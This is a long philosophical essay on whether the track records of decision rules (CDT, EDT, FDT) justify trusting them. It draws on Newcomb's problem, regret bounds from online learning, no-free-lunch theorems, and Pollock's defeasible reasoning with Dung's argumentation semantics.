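In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) analyzes the experiment on theories with the structural equations that statisticians use to study causes. An agent's decision theory is one variable in the model. Sjölander supposes that a policy-maker could set that variable for a whole population, perhaps through education, and asks which setting would lead to the highest expected utility.

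Let *x* be the small sum and *z* the large one. If the policy-maker gives everyone theory *d*, the average winnings are

E(U(d)) = x × P(agent two-boxes under d) + z × [1 − P(predictor forecasts two-boxing under d)].

Followers of CDT two-box. Followers of EDT one-box, provided that the forecasts are accurate enough. Write *c* for the probability of a two-boxing forecast if everyone follows CDT, and *e* for the same probability if everyone follows EDT. Then

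E(U(CDT)) = x + z × (1 − c)

E(U(EDT)) = z × (1 − e).

Subtracting the second from the first leaves x − z × (c − e). CDT therefore does better exactly when

c − e < x/z.

The difference c − e, which Sjölander calls Δ, measures how much the agent's theory influences the forecast. With the usual sums, x/z is 0.001. If the predictor can tell which theory someone follows, so that c = 0.9 and e = 0.1, then Δ is 0.8 and EDT wins by $800,000 − $1,000 = $799,000. If the predictor relies only on things that changing theories cannot alter, such as age and schooling, then Δ is zero and CDT wins by $1,000.

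Suppose that the predictor looks only at where people went to school, and that some schools produce mostly one-boxers and others mostly two-boxers. The forecasts could still be right 90% of the time, and one-boxers would be about $799,000 ahead in the records. But if we persuaded an adult two-boxer to follow EDT, the forecast would stay the same because her school would, and she would end up with $1,000 less. Two predictors could therefore produce identical records even though EDT does better with one and CDT with the other. We couldn't find out which kind we have from track records alone. We would have to know how the predictor works, or assign theories to people at random and see whether the forecasts match the assigned theories.

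Sjölander assumes that agents' beliefs about the relevant averages are correct, and that theories that always lead to the same act produce the same forecasts. The second assumption is close to Greene's ban on rewarding people for the theory they hold. When a theory affects people's utility only through the acts it recommends, as in the smoking lesion, Sjölander proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT. In the model, the lesion can influence who smokes only if some people follow neither theory, because followers of either theory who share the same correct beliefs all choose alike. Someone who knows that she follows EDT might therefore doubt that the correlation between smoking and cancer applies to her, which supports defenders of EDT who think she may as well smoke.

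A two-boxer can accept all of these formulas as advice on what to teach people who have not yet met the predictor. The formulas are relevant to the choice itself only if Greene is right that theories are what we should vary.

### Functional decision theory

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) defend functional decision theory (FDT) chiefly by arguing that its followers do better than followers of rival theories. They treat an agent's way of deciding as a mathematical function from her beliefs and goals to an act. According to FDT, she should ask which output of that function would give the best result, supposing that the output would be the same wherever anyone or anything computes or accurately predicts it.

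In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays against her psychological twin. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The agent can't influence her twin, so on CDT she should defect, which earns her an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does. The twin reasons the same way, and both leave with $1,000. A follower of FDT reasons that she and her twin are working through the same problem by the same method, so her twin will reach the same answer as she does. She therefore cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the pair to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Neither influences the other, but if one shows 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, we can be fairly sure that the other will too.

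In Newcomb's problem the predictor's model of the agent takes the place of the twin, so FDT recommends one-boxing, even when the boxes are transparent. A lesion doesn't model anyone's reasoning, so FDT recommends smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a follower of CDT already treats these problems differently, because before the prediction she would bind herself to take one box, but she would never bind herself not to smoke.

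They measure success by the average utility an agent would get if she faced a problem repeatedly. Suppose that she faces Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor and then the smoking lesion, where smoking is worth $1,000 to her. Her theory makes no difference to her risk of cancer, so we can leave that risk out. FDT's followers average $990,000 + $1,000 = $991,000. Followers of EDT who refrain from smoking average $990,000. CDT's followers average $11,000 + $1,000 = $12,000.

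FDT can't win in every problem, because someone could offer $1,000,000 only to people who follow EDT, or only to people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore restrict their claim to *fair* problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in the problem at hand. They know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival, but they admit that fairness is hard to define. For example, a game could punish anyone who makes the same choice as a copy of Fiona, their name for a follower of FDT. Fiona would always lose this game, and followers of other theories might not, even though the rule concerns only acts. The game seems unfair to her, but it may well pass Greene's test, because nobody loses for holding FDT as such.

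Their most disputed case is about blackmail. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 to the victim, unless the victim sends $1,000. Because publication would hurt the blackmailer too, she starts the program and sends a letter only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Under both EDT and CDT, a victim who receives the letter should pay. A follower of FDT refuses, so a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never sends her a letter. If the blackmailer sometimes wrongly expects a refuser to pay, refusing still costs less on average as long as she makes this mistake in fewer than 1 case in 1,000. At an error rate of 0.09%, a refuser loses $900 on average, while someone who always pays can expect to lose $1,000.

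Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, finds it insane to refuse to pay once the blackmail letter has arrived. He grants that he can't prove this from neutral premises, so he also questions whether FDT's followers do better. Among people who have received a letter, those who pay end up far better off. Among people who can see the million, and among people who can see that it isn't there, those who take both boxes end up $1,000 better off. FDT's followers do better only if we also count how often they get into each situation. Schwarz thinks it reasonable to count this if we are asking which rule an engineer should give an agent so that it scores well over its lifetime. But the best rule would still depend on the agent's surroundings and on what it cares about. For example, a follower of CDT who is proud enough to prefer ruin to submission won't pay blackmailers either.

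He also thinks Yudkowsky and Soares define "fair" to suit their own theory. A causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair by that definition, because the outcome depends on what is in the opaque box as well as on what the agent does. An evidential decision theorist will understand "depends on" in terms of evidence, and by that standard EDT often does better than FDT.

The best reply seems to come from a reader of Schwarz's post, who points out that the people who lose by following FDT are those the predictor got wrong. There are none if the predictor is perfect and few if it is very good. If we look only at people who received a letter, we leave out nearly everyone FDT helped, because they never received one. Schwarz agrees that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population. He thinks a better test is which theory gives better results across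 a wide range of decision problems, however they came about, but admits that he can't prove this either.

The reply works less well for another of Schwarz's cases. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, though he would rather exist and be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. A follower of CDT in his place remains childless and has a much better life. In the blackmail case, we could point to the many people who never got a letter. Here the only people missing from the comparison are those who were never born, and it is hard to count them as having done badly. A reader might object that a line of ancestors who all reasoned this way could never have begun, but the case requires only a man whose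 father probably followed FDT.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The two sides agree on several conditions for a fair comparison. The people compared should have the same goals and options, and their beliefs should match the real chances. Nobody should win or lose merely for holding a particular theory. The comparison should use averages over many cases, or chances worked out from the set-up, so that luck does not decide the result. It also has to separate the effect of a theory from the effect of whatever led people to hold it, as the example of the schools shows.

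Decision theorists disagree about whether to hold the forecast fixed. Causal decision theorists hold it fixed because the agent's act can't change it. Evidential decision theorists hold fixed only what the agent knows, so for them it matters whether she can see into the box. Greene holds it fixed only if adopting a different theory could not have changed it. Followers of FDT let it vary whenever it is an accurate prediction of the agent's decision, even if the predictor made it before she was born.

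No amount of data on winnings would end this disagreement, because all four could accept the same records and predict the same future winnings. But even causal decision theorists recommend becoming a one-boxer while one can still influence the forecast, which narrows the dispute.

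## From past success to future success

In Newcomb's problem, both camps can agree about what one-boxers will win, because the description of the problem specifies how reliable the predictor is. Outside thought experiments, we have to estimate such probabilities from what has already happened. Suppose nobody told the agent with the weekly lottery ticket the odds. After 1,000 weeks she has won 100 times and has $10,000, while her neighbour has $1,000. Taking the ticket has been the better rule so far, but it doesn't follow that it will be over the next 1,000 weeks, since the lottery might cut its prize to $5 tomorrow.

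### Hume's problem for rules of choice

The law of large numbers implies that her average will probably stay close to $10 a week if each ticket keeps its 1 in 10 chance of $100. The law doesn't establish that condition, which is a claim about future draws, so it can't show on its own that her past success will continue.

In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what could support a claim like that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, he thought there were two possible types of argument and neither would work. A "demonstrative" argument would have to prove that the future will resemble the past, but we can suppose without contradiction that the lottery changes. A "probable" argument would start from experience, for example that lotteries have nearly always kept their odds. But we can apply this to *future* lotteries only if we assume that they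 will resemble past ones, which is what we were trying to show. Hume didn't deny that people make such inferences, but he questioned their basis.

The same problem arises for rules as for lotteries. The policy of following whichever rule has the best record can't be justified by its own past success. Sterkenburg explains in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* that this defence either uses the policy to justify itself or requires a further policy for judging policies, which needs its own justification. The philosopher Wesley Salmon showed how little a circular defence is worth with the example of a man who always expects the opposite of what has happened so far. The man's method has nearly always failed, so by his own method it should work next time.

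### Reichenbach's argument from the long run

In the 1930s, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach accepted that nobody can show that induction will succeed. He tried to show the weaker claim that induction will succeed if any method does. He compared us to a patient who has a good reason to have an operation because his doctor knows that nothing else will save him, even though the doctor doesn't know whether the operation will.

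Reichenbach defended the *straight rule*, which takes the proportion observed so far as the estimate of the long-run proportion. After 100 wins in 1,000 draws, the estimate is 10%. If the proportion of wins has a limit, the estimate will eventually get as close to it as we like and stay that close, by the definition of a limit. If there is no limit, no other method can find one either.

One objection is that a method can succeed even when the proportion of wins has no limit. Suppose wins and losses come in runs that double in length: one win, two losses, four wins, eight losses. The proportion of wins swings between about one third and two thirds forever, yet anyone who spots the pattern can predict every outcome. Reichenbach replied that such a person would have a high proportion of correct predictions, so induction would advise us to trust her. Sterkenburg notes that Reichenbach never worked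 out how one method could both predict events and keep track of its rivals.

The other objection is that countless other methods share the straight rule's guarantee. Someone could insist that the chance of winning is 90% until the millionth draw, whatever happens, and only then adopt the straight rule. She would still find the limit, if there is one. Kevin Kelly (not the Kelly who worked out how much a gambler should bet) and Mayo-Wilson make the same point about scientific theories in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*. A scientist can dogmatically assert a complicated theory until a fixed date, change her mind if the complications haven't appeared, and still be sure of reaching the truth eventually.

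Sterkenburg concludes that if long-run success were enough to justify a method's current predictions, every possible prediction would be justified at any moment. The same is true of choices, since an agent who minimises expected utility in her first 10¹⁰⁰ choices and maximises it after that does as well in the limit as one who always maximises it.

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson suggest comparing methods by how directly they reach the truth, and in particular by how often they make a scientist change her mind. Suppose she announces a quadratic law when the data fit a straight line. If the data continue to fit a line, she must eventually switch to the linear law, or she would never reach the truth if the true law is linear. If a curve then appears, she must switch back, so she changes her mind twice, while a colleague who started with the linear law would have changed his only once.

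They prove, under some conditions on the problem, that preferring the simplest theory compatible with the data, and keeping it as long as it remains the simplest, minimises changes of mind in the worst case. This gives a reason to act one way rather than another now. But the reason concerns the worst case, and if the curve had shown up immediately, the scientist who guessed "quadratic" would have done better. The theorem also counts changes of mind, whereas someone choosing between lottery tickets and dollars wants to know how much money she will lose while learning.

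### An algorithm that learns from several rules

Computer scientists have studied that question under the name *prediction with expert advice*. The "experts" can be any rules that make a recommendation in each round, however foolish. The learner sees what they recommend, makes her own choice, and then finds out how well each rule would have done. She aims for low *regret*, which here means her total loss minus the total loss of the single rule in the set that was best in hindsight.

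In the easiest case, the learner knows that one of ten rules is never wrong. She can follow the majority of the remaining rules and discard every rule that makes a mistake. Whenever she is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules are wrong too, so the ten rules fall to at most five, then two, then one. She therefore makes at most three mistakes.

Usually every rule makes mistakes, and a learner can then follow whichever has the best record so far. Sterkenburg reports that this often works well but can fail badly if the leader keeps changing. Suppose rule A loses one unit in every odd round and nothing in even rounds, while rule B does the reverse. A learner who follows the leader, and follows A when they are level, starts with A and loses a unit. B is now ahead, so she switches to B and loses another. The rules are then level again, so she returns to A and the cycle repeats. After 1,000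 rounds each rule has lost 500 units and she has lost 1,000.

She can avoid this by dividing her trust between the rules. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi 2006) analyses the following method, in which each loss is a number between 0 and 1.

1. Give every rule a weight of 1.
2. In each round, follow the average of the rules' recommendations, counting each in proportion to its weight.
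3. When the result is known, multiply each rule's weight by e^(−η × its loss), where η is a small positive number called the learning rate.

The method soon gives very little weight to rules that lose a lot. With a suitable learning rate, it keeps the weights on A and B close to equal, and it loses about 509 units instead of 1,000.

Some choices can't be averaged. An agent can't buy half a ticket, for example, but she can pick one of the rules at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights. The guarantee below then applies to her expected loss, provided the results don't depend on which rule she draws.

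The guarantee comes from following the total weight of all the rules. It begins at N, the number of rules, and can never fall below the weight of the best rule. After T rounds that weight is e^(−ηL), where L is the best rule's total loss. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that a round in which the learner loses ℓ multiplies the total weight by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). If M is her total loss, then

e^(−ηL) ≤ N × e^(−ηM + Tη²/8).

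Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

M − L ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), and then

regret ≤ √((T ln N)/2).

This guarantee holds for every sequence of results, whether or not the rounds are independent or the odds stay the same. It requires only that losses lie between 0 and 1, and that a mixture of recommendations never loses more than the average of their separate losses. With ten rules and 1,000 rounds, regret is at most √(500 × 2.303), or about 34 units in total and 0.034 per round. The table shows how the per-round guarantee for ten rules improves as the number of rounds grows.

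| Rounds | Maximum regret | Maximum regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 10.7 | 0.107 |
| 1,000 | 33.9 | 0.034 |
| 100,000 | 339 | 0.0034 |

If the learner doesn't know in advance how many rounds there will be, she can lower the learning rate as she goes, but the limit for 1,000 rounds roughly doubles, from 34 to 68. If she does know, increasing the number of rules from ten to 1,000 raises the limit only from 34 to 59.

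Unlike Reichenbach's argument, this result restricts what a learner may do within a definite number of rounds. A learner who ignored the records for the first million rounds would violate that restriction.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that any of the rules is good. If the best of the ten loses 0.9 units a round, a loss of 934 units out of 1,000 may still be consistent with the theorem. The guarantee's usefulness also depends on the size of a unit. For the agent choosing between tickets and dollars, results range from $0 to $100, so one unit is $100. With two rules and 1,000 weeks, her expected winnings are within about $1,860 of whichever policy turns out better. That is useful if the tickets are genuine, because taking them typically earns $9,000 more than keeping the dollar. If the tickets are duds, the better policy, keeping the dollar, earns only $1,000, so the guarantee is compatible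 with her winning nothing.

### Using the guarantee to justify induction

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz thinks results like this supply what Reichenbach's argument lacked. He separates induction about events, such as expecting the sun to rise, from *meta-induction*, induction about the success of methods. Sterkenburg reconstructs Schurz's argument in two steps.

The first step of the argument is mathematical. Whatever the world is like, someone who weights the available methods by their past success will do nearly as well as the best of them. This remains true even if one of the methods is a fortune-teller who really can see the future, which justifies Reichenbach's claim that induction will notice a successful rival. The second step is the observation that ordinary induction, which Sterkenburg identifies with the scientific method, has so far done better than its competitors. So the meta-inductivist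 now gives it the most weight, and we are justified in relying on it. Schurz holds that this isn't circular, because the first step assumes nothing about the future and the second is only about the past.

Sterkenburg thinks the argument achieves a lot but has two limits. The method with the most weight may still not prevail, because many weak competitors can together outweigh it, so the argument works only if science has been *far* more successful than its rivals. It also justifies following science only for now. The theorem doesn't rule out that astrology will start to predict better than astronomy, and if that happened, the weights would shift.

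For decision theories, this means that a rule with a much better record than its competitors deserves to guide our next choice. This is a weaker claim than saying that the rule's followers will keep doing better, but it may be enough for someone who has to choose today.

### No free lunch

Other theorems seem to show that records are worthless. Suppose a rule will either succeed or fail in each of the next three rounds, which gives eight possible sequences. Whatever happens in the first two rounds, the third is a success in exactly half of the sequences that begin that way. So any method of predicting the third result is right half the time, averaged over all eight sequences. The same is true for sequences of any length. Mathematicians call such results *no-free-lunch theorems*, because a method that does better than average on some sequences must do worse on others.

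In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), the physicist David Wolpert, who proved some of the best-known versions of these theorems, considers someone who chooses between algorithms by their track record on fresh data. He concludes that, without a further assumption about the world, picking the algorithm that did worst works as well as picking the one that did best. This result does not depend on treating all sequences as equally likely. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021), Wolpert stresses that, loosely speaking, as many prior probability distributions favour one algorithm over a second as favour the second over the first.

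Rules A and B from earlier illustrate this. Someone who always follows the rule with the worse record, and follows B when they are tied, loses nothing in 1,000 rounds. The cautious learner with her weights loses about 509 units. But if we add that person's policy to her set of rules, she soon follows it, and her total loss with three rules is at most about 23 units.

The no-free-lunch theorems are compatible with the regret guarantee. If the results are fair coin tosses and ten rules guess them independently, each rule will be wrong about 500 times in 1,000, and so will the learner. By luck, the best of the ten will typically be wrong only about 476 times, so her regret is about 24, within the limit of 34. The guarantee holds even though fair tosses have no pattern for her to learn.

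A common reply is that our world isn't like that. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the world is clearly full of structure, and that exploiting structure is the best way to do well. Schurz and his co-author Paul Thorn object that this is circular, because we know only that the world has been structured so far. Instead, they attack the assumption that all sequences are equally likely. Anyone who makes it is certain in advance that she will never learn anything from experience, so it is less neutral than it may look. Whether she has seen 100 wins in 1,000 draws or 900, she must still put the chance of winning next week at 50%. Someone who starts out treating every long-run *proportion* of wins as equally likely would put it at 101/1,002, or about 10%, after 100 wins. Assuming that every infinite sequence is equally likely also means giving zero probability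 to all the worlds in which meta-induction does better in the long run than the methods it beats.

Wolpert accepts that some kinds of free lunch exist and says that meta-induction is just an example of one. He denies that it solves Hume's problem. He also takes Schurz to favour the assumption that all proportions are equally likely, which he says thousands of experiments in statistical physics contradict. In *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, Schurz (2023) replies that his argument doesn't depend on any particular prior.

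He seems to be right, since the proof of the guarantee uses no probabilities of events. But the guarantee is only that she won't do much worse than the best rule in her set. To expect that she will do *well*, or that the rule with the best record will keep its lead, she has to think some worlds more likely than others, and the no-free-lunch theorems show that she can't derive that opinion from mathematics.

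### Rules that share a record

The strongest recent criticism concerns the step from the records to a particular rule. The agent's 1,000 weeks are evidence for "always take the ticket", but they fit "take the ticket for 1,000 weeks, then always keep the dollar" just as well, because anyone following that rule would have won the same $10,000. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, calls such alternatives "Goodman methods", after the philosopher Nelson Goodman. At any time, there are methods that have agreed with ordinary induction so far but will depart from it in the next round or a later one. Since they all have the same record as ordinary induction, meta-induction gives no reason to prefer ordinary induction to them. Bakshi concludes that meta-induction doesn't justify induction even for now.

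His own list of methods doesn't quite establish this, because only one of them departs from induction in the *next* round. Suppose the agent's set contains "always take the ticket" and nine variants that switch to the dollar in nine different weeks, starting next week. Nine of the ten rules then still recommend next week's ticket. But she could equally have started with nine variants that all recommend the dollar next week and differ only later. Nine tenths of the weight would then be on the dollar, so the recommendation depends on which rules she put in the set, even though the records are the same.

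Schurz would exclude the variants because they are more complicated to state. Bakshi replies that this assumes simple rules are more likely to succeed, which is the sort of claim about the world that the argument was supposed to avoid. This seems right. She also can't avoid the choice by including every possible rule. With two options a week, there are 2ᵀ possible sequences of choices over T weeks. If each counts as a rule, ln N is 0.693T, and the guarantee only limits her regret to 0.59 a round, however long she continues. Tossing a coin every week gives a better guarantee, since its expected regret is at most 0.5 a round.

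So a learner has to start with a list that leaves out nearly all the possible rules, and the regret guarantee can't justify her choice of list. Bakshi raises the related problem of identifying which method produced the success, which is at least as hard for decision theories. If a businesswoman has prospered, we may be unable to tell whether she was maximising expected utility or following a rule of thumb that usually leads to the same choices.

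### Where learning from results fails

Even with a sensible list, there are situations in which a learner can satisfy the guarantee and still do badly.

Suppose the world changes halfway through 1,000 rounds, so that rule A is perfect for the first 500 and then loses a unit in each round, while rule B does the opposite. Each rule loses 500 units in total. The learner comes to trust A in the first half and takes most of the second half to unlearn that trust, so she also loses about 500 units. Her regret is almost zero, but someone who had switched at the right moment would have lost nothing. She can protect herself by including every rule of the form "follow A until round *k*, then B". With about 1,000 such rules, she would lose at most 59 units. Schurz wants to keep such contrived-looking rules off the list, but the learner needs them in this case.

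The world may also respond to her. Regret compares what she lost with what another rule would have lost given the same results, but the results might have been different had she followed that rule from the start. For example, suppose she plays 1,000 rounds against an opponent who cooperates in the first round and then copies her previous move. Each round, they get $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $4 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the opponent does in a round, she would earn $1 more by defecting, so after a few hundred rounds the algorithm leads her to defect almost every time. She finishes with a little over $1,000. Her regret as the algorithm measures it is tiny, yet she would have earned $3,000 by always cooperating. A predictor like Newcomb's, who responds to a choice before she makes it, creates a similar difficulty.

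The algorithm starts by giving all its rules equal weight, which is harmless when the worst outcome is a lost dollar but dangerous when a mistake can't be undone. If one of ten rules is fatal the first time anyone uses it, a learner who picks at random has a 10% chance of dying in the first round. A rule that is profitable until it causes a disaster is even worse, because she will choose it more often because of its good record.

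Death is the most dramatic case, but other irreversible choices can cause the same problem. Suppose she must choose between two doors that lock behind her. Behind one she will lose nothing in any later round, and behind the other she will lose one unit every round. If she has no idea which is which, she can't be sure of avoiding the permanent loss. No algorithm can guarantee that she will do nearly as well as someone who chose the other door, because she gets results to learn from only after she can no longer switch. When trying every option is unsafe, she needs another source of knowledge, such as watching what happened to other people or understanding what lies behind the doors.

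The guarantee doesn't help with a choice she will face only once. For ten rules and one round, it limits her regret to 1.07 units, but she couldn't lose more than one unit anyway. She needs 115 rounds to bring the limit down to a tenth of a unit per round, and more than 11,500 to bring it down to a hundredth. She could treat the choice as one of a series by grouping it with others that seem similar. But a track record can't settle whether Truman's decision about nuclear weapons belongs with other military decisions or with nothing else.

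In such cases it may be reasonable to act on a rule that has no record. Bakshi uses the philosopher John Norton's example of Marie Curie, who inferred that radium chloride has the same crystalline form as barium chloride. Norton thinks this was a good inference because what chemists already knew about crystals supported it. Inferences of that kind did not yet have a better record than their rivals, so someone who judged only by past success would have had no reason to trust hers.

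## A track record as a defeasible reason

The agent who has won with 100 of her 1,000 lottery tickets has a good reason to keep buying them, even though she can't prove that the odds will stay the same. Her reason is defeasible, because something she learns later could undermine it. To know how far to trust a track record, we need to know what could undermine the support it gives.

### Defeasible reasons and defeaters

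In a deductive argument, no further premise can stop the conclusion from following. If every ticket in a lottery pays $100 and she holds a ticket in that lottery, it follows that her ticket pays $100. If the ticket turns out to be worthless, one of the two premises was false. By contrast, if she hears that her usual lottery has cut its prize to $5, she should give up her conclusion about the next 1,000 weeks, although nothing she believed about the last 1,000 was wrong.

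Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, traces the term "defeasible" to H. L. A. Hart's 1948 work in the philosophy of law. He thinks Hume should have taken induction as a sign that good reasoning need not be deductive, instead of worrying that induction might be unreasonable. This dismisses Hume's worry a little too quickly, because Hume also wanted to know why experience supports one prediction rather than its opposite, and calling the support defeasible doesn't answer that.

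Pollock distinguishes two kinds of defeater. Suppose that every swan you have seen is white, and you conclude that all swans are. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells you that some are not. His testimony is a *rebutting* defeater, which is a reason to think the conclusion false. Then Simon, whom you trust, tells you that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark is an *undercutting* defeater, because it gives you a reason to doubt that what Herbert says is a good guide to what is true. It gives you no reason to think Herbert is wrong, since an incompetent ornithologist may be right by accident. But it restores your original conclusion, because you no longer have a reason to doubt it.

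Computer scientists rediscovered the idea when they needed programs that could reason from incomplete information. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, treats conclusions reached by default as beliefs that later observations may change. A default rule, as *Reiter's logic for default reasoning* sets it out, has a prerequisite, one or more justifications and a consequent. Anyone who accepts the prerequisite, and accepts nothing that contradicts a justification, may accept the consequent. For a track record, the rule could be:

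- prerequisite: followers of the rule have done well
- justifications: the record is complete, and conditions are still the same
- consequent: the rule will do well.

The agent may conclude that the decision rule will do well unless she already accepts that the record is incomplete. She doesn't have to show that it is complete. Reiter uses the term "extension" for a set of beliefs she could end up with. An extension contains what she started with, whatever follows deductively, the consequent of every default rule that applies, and nothing else. If she starts with only the good record, the only extension includes the belief that the decision rule will do well. Adding the fact that the record is incomplete to her starting beliefs removes that belief from the only extension.

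Whoever writes a default rule must list the possible undercutters in advance, as justifications. Pollock's definition is more flexible because it covers anything that stops the premises from supporting the conclusion, including things nobody had thought of.

### What could defeat the inference from a record

The inference from a track record has this form:

> Followers of rule R have done well in problems of kind K.
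>
> So, presumably, R will do well in problems of kind K in the long run.

"Well" must refer to the same measure in both lines, such as average winnings or growth rate. Meacham's phrase "prima facie" reason, which Greene quotes, is also Pollock's early term for a defeasible reason. Such a reason can be outweighed, or it can fail because the theory turns out to have nothing to do with its followers' riches. Seven kinds of information would defeat the inference or the way people want to use it.

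The first reason to doubt a track record is that it contains too few cases. After 44 of Verbeek's tickets, the standard deviation of the average is about $4.50, half of the $9 by which tickets beat the dollar on average. If tickets beat the dollar by only 90 cents, with the same amount of luck, she would need about 4,400 of them to be as sure. The number of cases she needs therefore depends on the size of the difference she is trying to detect. Someone who discovers that "followers have done well" is based on three tickets should withdraw the conclusion that the rule will do well, but should not infer that it will do badly.

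The record may also include only people who succeeded. A magazine might profile fifty rich founders who each put all their savings into their own company. As with the perfect coin-guesser, we would have read the same profiles whether investing all one's savings this way was a good rule or a bad one. A non-random sample is one of the standard undercutters in Pollock's *The Paradox of the Preface* (1986). The selection removes the profiles' support for the rule, but it is no reason to think that founders should keep their savings in the bank.

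Followers of a rule may have had better opportunities than other people. Suppose that firms which invest heavily during recessions grow faster than their rivals. If mostly firms with plenty of cash can afford to do this, they might have grown faster anyway, and a firm without cash can learn little from their record. Two-boxers make the same complaint about the record of one-boxers, who usually choose when the opaque box contains a million dollars.

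Then there are changes in the environment. Pollock argues that we have to presume that things stay as they are until we have reason to think otherwise. To check whether two clocks agree, you look at one and then the other, and assume that the first hasn't jumped in the meantime. But the presumption gets weaker over time. Suppose that a lottery has two possible sets of odds, and that each week it keeps the current set with a probability of 0.99 and otherwise switches. By Pollock's formula, the probability that it will be using today's odds *t* weeks from now is

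½ + ½ × 0.98ᵗ,

which is 91% after 10 weeks, 68% after 50 and 51% after 200. Knowing that a change has already happened defeats the presumption altogether. If your neighbour painted his white house blue yesterday, its years of being white are no reason to expect it to be white tomorrow. If the lottery has a new owner, the agent's inference from her old results is weaker. If the new owner has cut the prize to $5, she also has a rebutting defeater, because a ticket is now worth only 50 cents on average.

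A good record may also fail to reveal a small risk of ruin, as with the stock that hadn't crashed yet. Someone who sells cheap earthquake insurance may make a profit every year for decades. Learning that all the insured houses are on the same fault line would be a defeater, but the bare possibility of ruin is not, because if it were, no record would ever support anything.

A sixth defeater arises when people reward the use of the rule itself. Suppose a company promotes everyone who uses its official forecasting method, however bad the forecasts are. Employees who use the method have done well, and will presumably keep doing well while the policy lasts. But we can't infer from their success that the method is a good way to forecast, just as we couldn't infer that CDT is mistaken if a demon killed its followers. Nor can we infer that people outside the company would do well by using the method.

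### Choosing the reference class

The remaining defeater concerns K, the kind of problem. Every problem belongs to many kinds, and a rule may have a different record in each. Deciding which kind to use is what philosophers and statisticians call the *reference-class problem*.

Suppose a bettor always backs the favourite. Favourites have won 60% of all the races she has records for, but only 45% of those on wet ground, and today the ground is wet. She should use the second figure. Pollock turns this into a rule. If something is a G, and most Gs are F, that is a prima facie reason to think it is F. The more likely Gs are to be F, the stronger the reason. But if it is also an H, and Gs that are H are less likely to be F than Gs in general, this undercuts the first reason.

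His example is a theorem in a topology textbook by an eminent topologist. Most such theorems are true, so you have a good reason to believe this one. Then you read a review that reports a subtle mistake early in chapter 5, the chapter that contains your theorem. The mistake affects many of the later theorems. You should now judge yours by how often theorems are true in those circumstances.

The advice for choosing a reference class is to use the narrowest one for which you know the probability, but narrower classes contain fewer cases. Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the ground is wet, divide races into 1,024 classes. A record of 1,000 races then has less than one race per class on average, so a bettor who narrows the class enough to avoid the wrong one has too few cases to estimate the probability.

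Two kinds may also overlap without either being narrower. Suppose that favourites win 70% of evening races and 45% of races on wet ground, and that tonight's race is on wet ground. If the bettor has no records of evening races on wet ground, the two figures alone are compatible with any success rate for such races. Pollock gives a parallel case in which you are in a room without windows and Jones tells you that it is raining. Smith, who is just as reliable, then tells you that it isn't. Each reason defeats the other, which Pollock calls *collective defeat*, and you should form no belief about whether it is raining. The bettor should likewise form no belief about whether the favourite will win tonight, unless she knows enough about horses to judge which feature matters more.

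Greene's objection that EDT's success with an opaque box doesn't carry over to a transparent one is about the reference class.

### Answering the defeaters

A track record is a reasonable indication of long-run success if it is favourable by a stated measure and we have no good reason to believe that any of these seven things is wrong with it. We don't have to prove that each of them is absent. If we suspect one, further information may remove the suspicion, as Simon's remark about Herbert did.

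| Suspicion | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Too few cases | More cases, or a difference that is large compared with the luck involved |
| Only survivors | A list of everyone who adopted the rule, made before anyone knew the results |
| Unequal opportunities | Results for people who received the rule by lot |
| Changed environment | Evidence that whatever produced the earlier results still operates |
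| Rare ruin | Much older or wider records, or an understanding of the worst that can happen |
| Rewards for using the rule | Equal success among people who make the same choices without using the rule |
| Wrong reference class | Results from problems that share the features known to matter |

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung 1995) gives a method for working out which conclusions stand when defeaters have defeaters of their own. Dung considers only which arguments attack which, not what they are about. An argument is *acceptable* relative to a set of arguments if every argument that attacks it is attacked by a member of the set. A cautious reasoner starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, adds any that are acceptable relative to these, and repeats until there are none left to add. Dung calls the result the *grounded extension*.

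Suppose that a newsletter recommends a rule for betting and prints letters from ten customers who followed it for a year. All ten finished ahead. We then discover two more things, one after the other, which gives us three arguments:

- A: Ten followers of the rule finished ahead, so presumably the rule does well.
- B: The newsletter leaves out letters from customers who lost, so the ten letters don't support that conclusion.
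- C: The newsletter's complete accounts show that only these ten customers used the rule, so it left nobody out.

| Stage | Attacks | Nothing attacks | These defend | What stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We read the letters | None | A | – | A |
| We learn that it omits losers | B attacks A | B | – | B |
| We find the accounts | B attacks A, C attacks B | C | A | A and C |

In the last row, C is in because nothing attacks it. C attacks B, which keeps B out and defends A, since B is A's only attacker.

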